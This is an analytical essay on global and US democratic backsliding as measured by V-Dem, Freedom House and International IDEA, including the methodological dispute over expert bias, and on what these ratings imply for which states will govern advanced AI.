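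V-Dem classifies 74 percent of the world's people as living in autocracies in 2025, up from 50 percent in 2005. The figure depends on how it classifies a few large countries. V-Dem counts Indonesia and Mexico as electoral autocracies but says they are close enough to the line that they could be democracies. Reclassifying both would lower the figure by about five percentage points. Nigeria and Kenya are classified as democracies but are just as close to the line. Over three billion people, 41 percent of the world's population, live in countries that are autocratizing.

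The number of democracies has fallen much less than these figures might suggest, from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87. Their quality has changed more. Since 2009, the number of liberal democracies has fallen from 45 to 31, while the number of electoral democracies has risen from 46 to 56. A list of democracies would therefore have changed only modestly over that period, though many countries on it now have weaker limits on their governments.

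According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35. Freedom House compares one year with the next, so its count of 54 and V-Dem's count of 44 measure different things. Its count also treats a country that lost one point the same as Guinea-Bissau, which lost eight. Only 21 percent of people now live in Free countries, down from 46 percent two decades ago, although 76 of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005 have stayed Free the whole time. The population share fell so much mainly because Freedom House moved India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, from Free to Partly Free in 2021.

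Those 76 countries are the most encouraging part of the data for anyone who wants democracies to hold advanced AI. About one Free country in eight lost that status in twenty years. Countries that began as Partly Free did much worse. Of the 59 in 2005, 19 became Not Free and only 9 became Free. But the Free category is broad enough that a country can lose many points and stay in it, as the United States has.

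In 2025, more countries declined than improved for the eleventh year in a row, the longest such run since International IDEA's records began, according to its *Global Democracy Report* (September 2026). About 57 percent of countries fell on at least one important indicator between 2020 and 2025. That sounds worse than it is, because a country is counted if only one of its many indicators falls. If a country had 20 indicators and each had an independent 4 percent chance of falling, it would have a better than even chance of being counted.

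The preface to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) reports that 81 percent of scores across all countries and indicators did not change. Kevin Casas-Zamora, the organization's head, calls this "a story of stagnation, not transformation". He worries most about the rule of law, because it is declining from an already low level. Many newer democracies never built strong courts or anti-corruption bodies.

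### Which freedoms fell most

All three organizations find that freedom of expression has declined sharply. By V-Dem's scores, in the ten years to 2000 it improved in 52 countries and worsened in 5, while in the ten years to 2025 it improved in 11 and worsened in 44. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026) reports that over two decades the global average fell 17 percent for personal expression and 15 percent each for media freedom and due process, the right to fair treatment by police and courts. International IDEA finds that freedom of expression, freedom of the press and access to justice are at their lowest in more than thirty years, and judicial independence is at its lowest in 36.

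V-Dem's individual questions show this in more detail. Government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, academic and cultural freedom in 41, and journalists' self-censorship and repression of civil society groups in 39 each. Torture, which had never before been among the 20 questions with the most widespread declines, worsened in 33. In 31 countries the legislature became less able to investigate the executive in practice.

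Elections have deteriorated in fewer countries than freedom of expression has. V-Dem finds that the quality of elections worsened in 22 countries over the decade, about half as many as for freedom of expression, and improved in 7. International IDEA's *Cracks in the bedrock* (2026) reports declines in the credibility of elections in about one country in five, and in freedom of expression or of the press in almost one in four. Stable states, including Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom, have also had some of these problems.

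The order of these losses is bad for the control of AI. Journalists, researchers, civil society groups and legislative inquiries are the most likely to expose a government's misuse of a surveillance model, and all of them can be weakened well before anyone tampers with an election. Voters could still remove the government, but they might not know about the misuse.

### Countries, people or money

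V-Dem publishes several world averages of the Liberal Democracy Index, and they give very different impressions of how bad things are.

| Weighted by | Peak | Fall by 2025 | Back to the level of | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each country counts once) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 | The average state |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 | The government an average person lives under |
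| GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years | The governments that control the world's economic output |

Another average, weighted by land area, is back at its 1989 level, though it seems to have little relevance to questions about AI.

Nord and colleagues prioritize the population-weighted average. Democracy is rule by the people, they argue, so it matters how many people have it, and progress in the Seychelles doesn't make up for decline in India. Weighting by population is reasonable for measuring how much freedom people have. It is less suitable for estimating how likely a government is to backslide, because each government is then one case, even India's, with 1.4 billion people.

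Whether an average weights countries by population or counts them equally makes a large difference. If a country with a sixth of the world's people falls by 0.3 on the index, the population-weighted average falls by 0.05, about two fifths of its total fall since 2003, while the country average falls by less than 0.002.

Weighted averages can also fall when no country's politics have changed. In a world with one democracy, scoring 0.8, and one autocracy, scoring 0.05, the GDP-weighted average is 0.65 if the democracy produces 80 percent of output. If the autocracy then grows faster until it produces 40 percent, the average falls 23 percent, to 0.50, though neither country's score has changed. Some of the real fall since 2000 must have happened this way, because China's economy has grown much faster than those of the rich democracies. But the sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 came from democratic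 decline in the United States.

For the question of who will govern advanced AI, the GDP-weighted average is the most useful of these, since building AI takes a lot of money. In 2000 it stood at 0.60, far above anything the country average has ever reached, because the richest states were mostly strong democracies. It has now fallen to about 0.38, almost the same as the country average of 0.37. These figures no longer support the assumption, reasonable in 2000, that a technology only rich countries could afford would end up mainly with liberal democracies.

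AI is much more concentrated than GDP, though. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a compute-weighted average would be mostly the US score. World averages can show how common backsliding has become without showing whether the states that hold AI are backsliding.

### The principal investigators' objection

The 2026 report by Nord and colleagues includes a commentary by Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators. They have written one each year since 2024. They consider the data very good and support much of the analysis, but they find some of the conclusions, including those about the extent of the recent global decline, "overstated and lacking in nuance". They blame the way the report combines scores, its lack of attention to uncertainty, and its inflated language.

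They object to population weighting because a few very large countries may drive much of the trend. They object to counting moves between types of government because the dividing lines are arbitrary, as Zambia's change of category in 2005 illustrates. They also object to the emphasis on episodes because the start and end points are "in many respects arbitrary" and may affect the conclusions.

An alternative is to give every country equal weight and compare its 2015 and 2025 scores, with 95 percent intervals to show the uncertainty. On this comparison, more countries declined than improved, but most did not change significantly.

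Between 2024 and 2025 the average Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The researchers call the democratic decline of the United States the big story of the year.

The critics are right about the language. "Democracy is back to 1978 levels" is true only of the population-weighted average, and someone who read only the headline might think most countries had lost what they gained after the Cold War. The critics' objection to episodes is less damaging, because Nord and colleagues also compare 2015 with 2025 directly. They find that 48 countries declined substantially on the Liberal Democracy Index and 15 improved. The number of decliners is close to the count of 44 autocratizing countries, so the choice of start dates can't be creating the trend. Roughly two thirds of countries didn't change much, and among those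 that did, about three declined for every one that improved.

The one-year comparison is a weak test of backsliding, which is gradual by definition. A country losing 0.03 a year might never show a significant change from one year to the next but would lose 0.3 in a decade.

The commentary breaks the Electoral Democracy Index into its components and averages each one across countries. On average, neither the right to vote nor the quality of elections in countries that still hold them has declined. Freedom of expression and of association fell first, which fits Bermeo's account of elected leaders attacking democratic freedoms from within. More recently, the score for whether officials are elected has fallen, mostly because of coups and other armed takeovers in places such as Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. The researchers think that people preoccupied with the United States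 and other prominent countries tend to overlook this second kind of decline.

Their finding on elections is milder than the counts from V-Dem and International IDEA because their sample excludes countries where elections have stopped, and because an average across the remaining countries barely changes when election quality drops in a dozen or so of them.

Of the two kinds of decline, the slow kind under elected leaders matters more for the states that might hold advanced AI, because none of the countries named as examples of the other kind is a leading AI developer or a major link in the chip supply chain. A count of 44 autocratizing countries includes both kinds.

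The investigators decline to forecast, writing that their data end with 2025 and that people often extrapolate too much from current trends. That is sensible for the publishers of a dataset, but any decision now about which governments should hold advanced AI in 2030 implies a forecast about those governments.

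## Whether countable events show the same decline

If V-Dem's experts have all grown harsher over the years, their ratings may show a decline that never took place. One way to check is to count events that take little judgment to identify, such as governments losing elections. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng did this for the whole world and found little evidence of decline over the previous decade. A journal published their article in a special issue with replies, several by the people who produce the ratings.

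### What Little and Meng counted

Little and Meng distinguish countable indicators, which they call objective, from expert-coded ones. An indicator is countable if qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. The winner's vote share is countable, but whether an election was "free and fair" is not.

They define democracy narrowly, around elections that governments can lose and whose losers accept the result. They include press freedom and limits on the executive only where they can find something to count. They reason that leaders who ban parties, bully the press or pack election commissions do it to stay in office, so if more leaders were succeeding, incumbents should be losing less often. Their data run from 1980 to 2021, though some series start later or stop earlier.

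| What they counted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elections the ruling party lost | Rose until about 2000, then no clear trend |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Fell slowly |
| Elections with legal opposition parties and a choice on the ballot | Rose sharply in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and removing the leader | Term limits flat in recent decades, the others rising slightly |
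| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Only the jailing of journalists clearly got worse. Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators, excluding jailed journalists, into a single index. In 2020 the index was close to its highest level ever, while the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House had slipped modestly. Weighting countries by population produces a fall from about 2018, but most of it disappears when India and China are excluded.

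They say that the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy is too weak to justify how confidently people assert it. They accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, and they don't claim to have shown that democracy is holding steady worldwide.

### Gloomier experts or subtler leaders

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between the ratings and the counts, and accept that both may be partly true. One is that experts have become more pessimistic. In their model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in experts' shared mood. If democracy does not change, but years of news about Hungary lead experts to rate every country 0.03 lower, the average falls by 0.03.

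Little and Meng suggest several reasons experts might have grown more pessimistic. Phones and social media make abuses easier to see, so the same amount of abuse produces more coverage. Experts' standards may have risen. Many experts live in the United States and worry about its politics, and the most worried may be the most likely to volunteer. Mentions of "democratic backsliding" and "democratic erosion" in the New York Times and in academic work rose steeply in the 2010s, much faster than the ratings fell. Little and Meng admit that coverage might also rise because there is more backsliding to cover.

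The other explanation is that leaders have swapped blatant violations for subtle ones, which experts notice but which don't show up in event counts. Little and Meng doubt that this explains much. If leaders now face worse consequences for getting caught, they should break fewer rules overall. If they have become better at subtle cheating, they should be winning more elections, but they aren't.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because election results also depend on how popular governments are. Suppose voters have grown unhappy with their governments and would vote out half of them in fair elections, but unfair rules keep some in office, so only 40 percent lose. If 40 percent also lost a decade earlier, when the rules were fair and voters were happier, the share of governments losing would not change, even though elections had become less fair. Little and Meng raise this possibility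 and say they know of no evidence for it.

### What the counts leave out

Morland, the invented country whose prime minister captured its courts, would do well on most of this list. Every party is legal and on the ballot, officials count the votes honestly, no journalist is in jail, and the prime minister has broken no term limit. Her side holds at most 65 percent of the seats, and one of the databases gives full marks for legislative competition to any country whose largest party has less than 75 percent. Her re-election counts against Morland, though healthy democracies often re-elect governments too.

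*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers, argues that modern backsliding happens mostly in the courts, the press and civil society, which the counts miss. It also argues that the counts themselves depend on judgment. In an internal check of the database that supplies much of the election data, two people coded the same cases and agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent of the time on one question.

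Agreement on how to code an indicator also doesn't make it a good measure of democracy. They point out that anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its name, but North Korea, a dictatorship, would pass that test.

They then looked at how individual countries rate on the twelve-part index. China scored a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the indicators had data for it and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey had its best score in 1980, the year of a military coup.

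In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng reply to their critics that they built the index to summarize world trends and had warned readers against using it to score individual countries. That is fair, since errors in single countries can cancel out in an average. Gaps in the data may not cancel out, though. Knutsen and colleagues found that countries with missing indicators were more likely to be declining, which would bias the average toward stability. But they measured decline with V-Dem's own index, the measure in dispute.

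Gorokhovskaia, Freedom House's research director, replies in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) that the organization's scores for elections have barely moved since 2005, and even improved slightly for a while. Lower scores for freedom of expression, freedom of association and the rule of law have driven the decline it reports. So Freedom House largely agrees with Little and Meng about elections, but disagrees about how much the other areas matter.

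Her best example is Russia. The Committee to Protect Journalists, whose data Little and Meng use, recorded 31 killings of journalists there before 2010 and six afterward. By that count press freedom improved, but independent media survive only outside the country. In Nicaragua the committee recorded two murders since 1993 and two journalists in prison, yet in 2021 alone the government oversaw the closure of 20 news outlets and seized newspapers' ink and paper.

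Gorokhovskaia also rejects the idea that experts base their scores on impressions. A Freedom House analyst who proposes a new score must point to a real event, or the end of a gradual change, and show evidence of its effect. In 2022, 72 percent of the analysts lived outside the United States.

Records of individual political events are a third kind of evidence, alongside ratings and election counts. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 5,979 such events, including reductions in judicial independence and legislative oversight. It applies the dataset to Turkey, where V-Dem's score and the Little and Meng index moved together until about 2012, after which V-Dem's score fell sharply and the index stayed flat. The number of recorded events jumped in 2013, when police violently put down protests, and in 2016, when the government made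 mass arrests after a failed coup, but neither crackdown changed who was on the ballot.

Event counts can rise because reporting has increased, and Little and Meng cite an earlier version of the same dataset as a sign that it has. Nobody can fully separate this effect from a real increase in events. The dataset also counts a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest as one event each.

### Looking for gloom among the experts

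Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs of pessimism in V-Dem's own data. If experts everywhere had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined significantly, 11 improved and more than 100 did neither. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, though pessimism might mainly affect scores for countries that resemble those in the news. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had gone back and changed any of their old scores, and their changes did not lean toward pessimism. This is weak evidence, since most people whose views have darkened probably won't bother to revise answers from years ago.

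In *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way agree with Little and Meng that the news cycle may sway V-Dem's expert coders. They ask why those experts lowered Ukraine's score after 2014, when its new government allowed fairly free elections and a lively press and held no opposition leaders under arrest.

Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys American political scientists about democracy, searched 19 waves of its surveys for bias. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, reasoned that gloom should be strongest among the most engaged experts. They didn't find this:

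- Political scientists who answered many of the surveys were no gloomier than those who answered one.
- Those who never used Twitter gave American democracy 65 out of 100 in October 2022, those who used it without posting regularly about democracy gave it 68, and those who posted about it weekly gave it 66.
- The 60 respondents whom V-Dem had invited to be coders rated democracy higher than the others did in 12 of 13 countries.
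- The experts consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did.

These results make it unlikely that V-Dem recruits unusually pessimistic people. They can't show whether political scientists as a whole have become too pessimistic, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, because nearly every comparison is between political scientists. The surveys also began only in 2017, after the bias is supposed to have set in.

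V-Dem ran the most direct test itself. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem coders, about a fifth of those active in 2024. They registered their analysis plan in advance so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterward. Of the coders surveyed, 88 percent thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country, but they could just as well be generalizing from the country they know best.

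The team randomized the order of the questions to find out which way the influence ran. About half of the experts first answered a question about democracy worldwide, then rated the trend in their own country. The others rated their own country first. If thinking about the world makes experts judge their own country more harshly, the first group should have given lower ratings.

On a scale where 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement, the first group averaged 0.31 and the second 0.35. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval that put the first group between 0.11 lower and 0.02 higher than the second.

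The team also asked about trends in restaurant quality, an unrelated subject, and there the reminder significantly lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep a general mood from affecting their judgment of the subject they know. A skeptic could answer that the reminder did make the experts gloomier, and that its effect on democracy ratings was in the same direction. The two effects were not significantly different. With 334 people, the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05. The reminder was also mild, since these experts had been hearing about backsliding for years, a limitation that Meng herself had pointed out to the team.

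Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' opinions with the scores those experts had given V-Dem. For each expert, they calculated the change in scores between 2012 and 2023 on the questions behind the Liberal Democracy Index, where the largest possible change is 1. Moving from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic view of the world was associated with a difference of 0.09 in that change. For views of the expert's own country, the difference was 0.16. The researchers conclude that global pessimism plays "a minor role at most".

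But the worldwide decline is small too, with these experts' scores falling by an average of only 0.03. Their average view of the world trend was 0.18, where 0.5 would mean no change. If the whole 0.09 were bias, making every expert neutral would raise the average score by 0.09 × (0.50 − 0.18), or about 0.03, and the decline would vanish. Some of the 0.09 must reflect what experts know about their countries, so it surely isn't all bias. On the other hand, if pessimists and optimists had both raised their standards, comparing them would not reveal it. The study is good evidence that pessimism doesn't produce large drops in particular countries, but much weaker evidence about the small drop in the world average.

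Language models can't settle the question yet either. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) tested two models as substitutes for V-Dem's experts. Their scores mostly matched the experts', but where they differed, one model was consistently too harsh and the other too generous. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested other models on 53 indicators in 171 countries, and all of them did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, which are the ones that matter for detecting backsliding.

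### Where the two sides ended up

In their reply to the critics, Little and Meng conceded that their counts capture only part of democracy, and that more data on civil liberties might have revealed substantial backsliding. They agreed that they had not tested directly for bias. They also played down the gap between their index and those of V-Dem and Freedom House, which show a modest recent decline, while their own is mostly flat with an even smaller fall at the end.

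They held to their main finding, that competition in elections has not declined, and noted that none of the replies disputed it. They also said that none of the tests of bias covered the kind they meant, a change in all experts' standards over time. And they asked their critics, if leaders have weakened people's rights, "why are they not staying in power longer?" Perhaps attacks on democracy haven't become more common, or perhaps voters punish the leaders who make them.

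Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues reach an estimate between the two positions in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024). They trained a statistical model to predict democracy scores from 26 observable facts, such as seat shares and changes of government. They used only data from before 2000, when talk of backsliding could not have influenced the experts, and then used the model to predict scores for the years since. V-Dem's average Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022. The predicted average peaked later, in 2017, and fell from 0.553 to 0.542, less than a third as much. The gap between actual and predicted scores was much wider for Freedom House, perhaps because it reworded some questions and added analysts around 2006.

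The model was also more optimistic than V-Dem about Hungary, India and Turkey. Since Little and Meng accept that Hungary has backslid, part of the gap must come from real changes that the observable facts don't capture. The most defensible reading is that the average country's democracy has declined a little, and that expert ratings probably exaggerate the decline somewhat while the counts understate it.

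### What matters for a few powerful states

This dispute has very little to do with whether any particular state is backsliding, and a calculation by Little and Meng shows why. If experts wrongly marked ten countries down by a fifth of the scale, the world average would fall by (2/10) × (10/200), or 0.01. The same arithmetic applies if the ten countries really have declined. All the main AI powers and chip-making states could fall that far, and the world average would hardly change. Little and Meng's findings could therefore be entirely correct and still give no reassurance about the states that matter most to who will govern advanced AI.

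Counting election defeats works poorly when studying only a few countries, because the events are too rare. The United States elects a president every four years, so a decade gives two or three observations. The counts also measure little of what restrains a government between elections. Little and Meng's measures of executive limits cover only whether the constitution contains certain rules and whether leaders try to evade term limits. No indicator in their index records whether a president obeys a court order or whether a ministry gives documents to a committee.

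The United States in 2025 shows how far expert ratings can diverge from counts of events. The ruling party had lost the White House in 2024, which counts in favor of American democracy. According to V-Dem, the country's Liberal Democracy Index then fell by 0.18 in a single year, mostly because of weaker oversight of the executive and less freedom of expression. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in years when one takes place, so the election scores still described 2024. V-Dem's Staffan Lindberg said before the 2026 midterms that they would be a "critical test" of American elections. The ratings and the counts could both be right, because a country can have elections that the government loses and weak limits on what the government does between them.

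The worldwide pessimism that Marquardt and colleagues measured among experts is much too small to explain a fall of 0.18. Greater alarm about the United States in particular could explain more of it, and all the tests of bias described above predate the 2025 ratings. Bright Line Watch found that experts' views of American democracy closely track those of Democratic voters and had moved far from those of Republicans by 2020, though the gap later partly closed. The experts may still be right, but their closeness to one party's voters is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their judgment.

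Somebody could collect data for a dozen states on the court orders that officials ignored, the subpoenas they refused and the inspectors they dismissed. Little and Meng ask for global data of this kind on attacks on judicial independence. Such counts would need careful reading, as do counts of journalists killed in Russia. In Morland, the number of court orders that the government defied would drop to zero by the third year, because the new judges no longer rule against the prime minister. Anyone counting defied orders would therefore also have to count how often the courts rule against the government.

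## Ratings of the states that hold advanced AI

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so its democracy rating matters more to plans for advanced AI than any other country's. That rating fell sharply in 2025. The other states with a large role in AI range from some of the world's strongest democracies to some of its harshest autocracies, and most of their ratings have barely changed in a decade.

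### What fell in the United States

The United States scored 0.79 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. During 2025 it fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. V-Dem's margin of error is about 0.05 either way, so the 2025 rank could be anywhere from about 42nd to about 61st.

Nord and colleagues publish the scores that make up the index:

| Component | Earlier score | 2025 | Lowest level since |
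|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's power over the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 | More than 100 years ago |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 | The end of the Second World War |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 | The late 1960s |
| Courts' power over the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 | 1900 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 | Not given |

Congress's score fell the most because it largely stopped checking the president. On a scale from 0 to 4, the experts' rating of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Their rating of oversight more broadly fell from 3.2 to 1.4, which means Congress would probably not question illegal conduct by the executive. Nord and colleagues point out that the administration cancelled or redirected money Congress had appropriated. President Trump signed 225 executive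 orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Trump also dismissed inspectors general, the officials who audit departments from inside, at 17 or more agencies.

On freedom of expression, the same authors cite Trump's lawsuits against the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, a Defense Department rule that reporters publish only "authorized" information, and the use of federal funding to press universities to change their teaching and admissions. Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite a tracker that lists 2,651 Trump "actions and statements", but a threat on social media is much less serious than a dismissal.

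V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score carries over their judgment that the 2024 elections were free and fair. The administration's actions in 2025 to change how elections work therefore could not lower the score much.

The Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, almost entirely because of freedom of expression. The average of the three scores for limits on the executive and individual rights fell from about 0.89 to 0.75. Under V-Dem's formula, the Liberal Democracy Index would have ended at about 0.65 if only the electoral index had fallen, and at about 0.66 if only the limits had weakened, so each accounts for roughly half the drop. The fall from 0.89 to 0.75 is more relevant to whether Congress and the courts could stop a president from misusing an AI system. That fall is serious, but smaller than the fall in the Liberal Democracy Index.

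That 0.75 puts the United States just below Jordan, at 0.76, and Singapore, at 0.77. Jordan's king appoints the prime minister, and it is hard to believe that Jordan's parliament and courts restrain him better than American ones restrain a president. The differences are within the margin of error, but the comparison suggests that V-Dem is more reliable for tracking change within one country than for comparing very different countries.

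The American decline has been unusually fast by V-Dem's measure. Nord and colleagues calculate that an equal fall took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade each under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. But Orbán rewrote Hungary's constitution, while much of the American change came through executive orders and congressional inaction. The American damage could be easier to undo, because a later president can revoke an order and a later Congress can start investigating.

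### Why the raters agree on direction and disagree on category

Freedom House still rates the United States Free, with 81 points out of 100. The score fell three points for 2025, tying Bulgaria for the largest decline among Free countries. It is now the lowest since Freedom House began publishing it on this scale in 2002. The country has lost 12 points over two decades, under both Republican and Democratic presidents.

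Freedom House and V-Dem give much the same reasons for the 2025 decline. Freedom House lists gridlock in Congress, presidents acting alone, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption. They assign different categories because they combine the evidence differently and use different cutoffs.

Freedom House adds up its 25 indicators, so if a country's legislature stops overseeing its executive and the relevant indicator drops from 4 to 2, the country loses two points out of 100, however important that oversight was. V-Dem multiplies some of its scores together, so a weak check reduces the credit a country gets for its elections. Freedom House's top category is also much broader than V-Dem's. In 2025 Freedom House promoted Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi to Free, while V-Dem gives them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.46 on its Liberal Democracy Index. V-Dem removed the United States from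 its top class with a score of 0.57. A Free rating is thus a low standard for a government that is supposed to restrain itself with superintelligence, and an alliance that admitted every Free country would include some whose courts V-Dem's experts rate poorly.

The organizations also disagree about when the decline happened. Wike (2026) compares their scores for the Pew Research Center in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*. In 2005 Freedom House gave the United States 93 and V-Dem gave it 0.79. Freedom House's score had fallen to 84 by 2024, so three quarters of its 12-point loss since 2005 came before Trump's second term. V-Dem's score rose to 0.85 by 2008, fell to 0.73 during Trump's first term, and returned to its 2005 level in 2023. By V-Dem's measure, the whole net decline since 2005 took place in 2024 and 2025.

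The two sets of scores have different implications for anyone planning around the United States. A long decline under both parties suggests that changing the president won't fix much, while a collapse in two years suggests that it might. Neither set is precise enough to show which occurred.

More recent assessments point the same way. International IDEA's 2026 report puts American democratic performance at its lowest in 50 years of measurement, according to *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026). This adds little, because International IDEA draws partly on V-Dem's data. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), a new quarterly assessment, covers 1 July to 16 October 2026. It rates one of its eight categories "stable" and five, including elections, "under pressure". The other two, government accountability and the media, get its worst status, "serious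 concern", and correspond to the two components that fell most on V-Dem's index. V-Dem and Freedom House use different people and methods, so their agreement on the two worst areas is some evidence, though both sets of analysts were following the same news.

### The case for a stronger president

The administration and the scholars who share its constitutional views think much of this repairs democracy. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president, which they read as all of it. They argue that officials who run agencies, write regulations and bring prosecutions use the president's power, so the president must be able to direct and dismiss them. Otherwise, in their view, unelected officials whom voters can't remove govern the country. A February 2025 executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, argues that the government is accountable to the people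 only if officials with vast executive power answer to the elected president.

The argument, known as unitary executive theory, is older than Trump's presidency. Justice Antonin Scalia defended it in a Supreme Court dissent in 1988, and the law professors Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash set out its historical basis in a 1994 article. Nord and colleagues unfairly call it "a fringe constitutional doctrine". In 2020 the Supreme Court relied on the same clause of Article II when it ruled that Congress could not protect the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president.

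The theory is also right that an election gives voters little control if the winner can't direct the state. For example, an agency that licensed powerful AI models but answered to no elected official would be hard to call accountable.

The raters' better answer is that most of what they measured lies outside the executive branch. V-Dem's score for whether elected officials actually hold power hasn't changed for the United States in over 50 years. The large declines were in congressional oversight and freedom of expression. A president's right to dismiss his own officials doesn't include a right to cancel spending that Congress has ordered or to punish law firms for representing his opponents. Four federal judges ruled that Trump's orders against law firms were unconstitutional. Trump has also claimed more power than the theory allows. He has said that only his "own morality" limits his powers,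 and that courts can restrict his domestic agenda in some circumstances but Congress can't.

A defender could reply that voters also elected the Republican Congress of 2025, and that supporting the president was its decision to make. But one party has often held the White House and both houses of Congress without such a fall. V-Dem gave the United States 0.85 in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats controlled all three.

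V-Dem's score for the United States was 0.80 in 2006, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and 0.84 in 2007, after Democrats had taken Congress. The new Congress may have overseen the president more closely, or the experts, whose views of American democracy resemble those of Democratic voters, may have given a higher score because they preferred the new Congress. I can't tell which from the scores. But even if bias caused the entire 0.04 rise, it would have to be several times larger to explain the drop in 2025.

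The raters and unitary executive theorists still disagree about inspectors general and other officials with some independence inside the executive branch. The raters count these officials as a check, while the theorists see them as an obstacle to an elected president. This matters in practice for AI because an inspector general is one of the few people outside a program's chain of command who can examine how a department uses a classified system.

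### The November 2026 midterms

Nord and colleagues worried about the midterms well before they took place. The Justice Department had asked nearly every state for its voter registration lists and sued the 24 that refused. The FBI had searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, the center of Trump's claims of fraud in 2020. An executive order of March 2025 demanded proof of citizenship for voter registration and restricted voting by mail, although the Constitution leaves the running of elections largely to the states. Courts blocked many of the order's provisions. Forty percent of the country's election officials had left their jobs since 2020.

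The president's party then lost both houses of Congress to the Democrats by wide margins, as the law firm WilmerHale records in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The Democrats take control in January 2027.

The result is good evidence on whether a government can lose, which Little and Meng consider the central question. The administration may have tried to tilt the vote, but it did not control the outcome. The result is weaker evidence about how fair the rules were. If rule changes had taken two points from Democrats everywhere, they would have lost a close election but still won this one comfortably. The Hungarian opposition likewise won in 2026 even though Orbán had spent years tilting the playing field. V-Dem's experts will rate the conduct of the vote for the first time since 2024 in their next dataset, which should appear in spring 2027.

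The 2025 losses were concentrated in restraints on the president between elections, which the midterms don't directly test. The test of those restraints begins in January, when committees with Democratic chairs can issue subpoenas, hold hearings and refuse money, including for the military's AI contracts. The president keeps his veto, which takes two thirds of both houses to override, and can tell officials not to comply with Congress's demands. If they obey him, Congress will depend on courts to enforce those demands.

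The administration argues that winning an election gives a president the authority to direct the state. By the same reasoning, Congress has the authority to oversee the state because it is also elected, so an administration that believed its own argument would hand over the documents.

The new Congress will not affect V-Dem's ratings until the scores for 2027, which will come out in 2028, because the old Congress sat throughout 2026. In several of the plans for advanced AI, the most important decisions are expected by about 2028.

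### Other states with a role in AI

The following scores are V-Dem's for 2025. "Little change" means no change since 2015 that V-Dem considers both substantial and statistically significant.

| State | Score | World rank | Direction | Main role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 | Little change | Home of the developer Mistral |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 18 | Little change | ASML's chipmaking machines |
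| South Korea | 0.74 | 22 | Rising | Memory chips, some leading models |
| Japan | 0.73 | 24 | Little change | Chemicals and tools for chipmaking |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 29 | Little change | TSMC's chip factories |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 | Falling slowly | Google DeepMind, government testing of models |
| Israel | 0.59 | 48 | Little change | Chip design |
| India | 0.26 | 105 | Falling | Software engineers, a very large market |
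| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 155 | Little change | Data centers, investment |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 167 | Little change | Data centers, investment |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | Little change | Second in models and compute |

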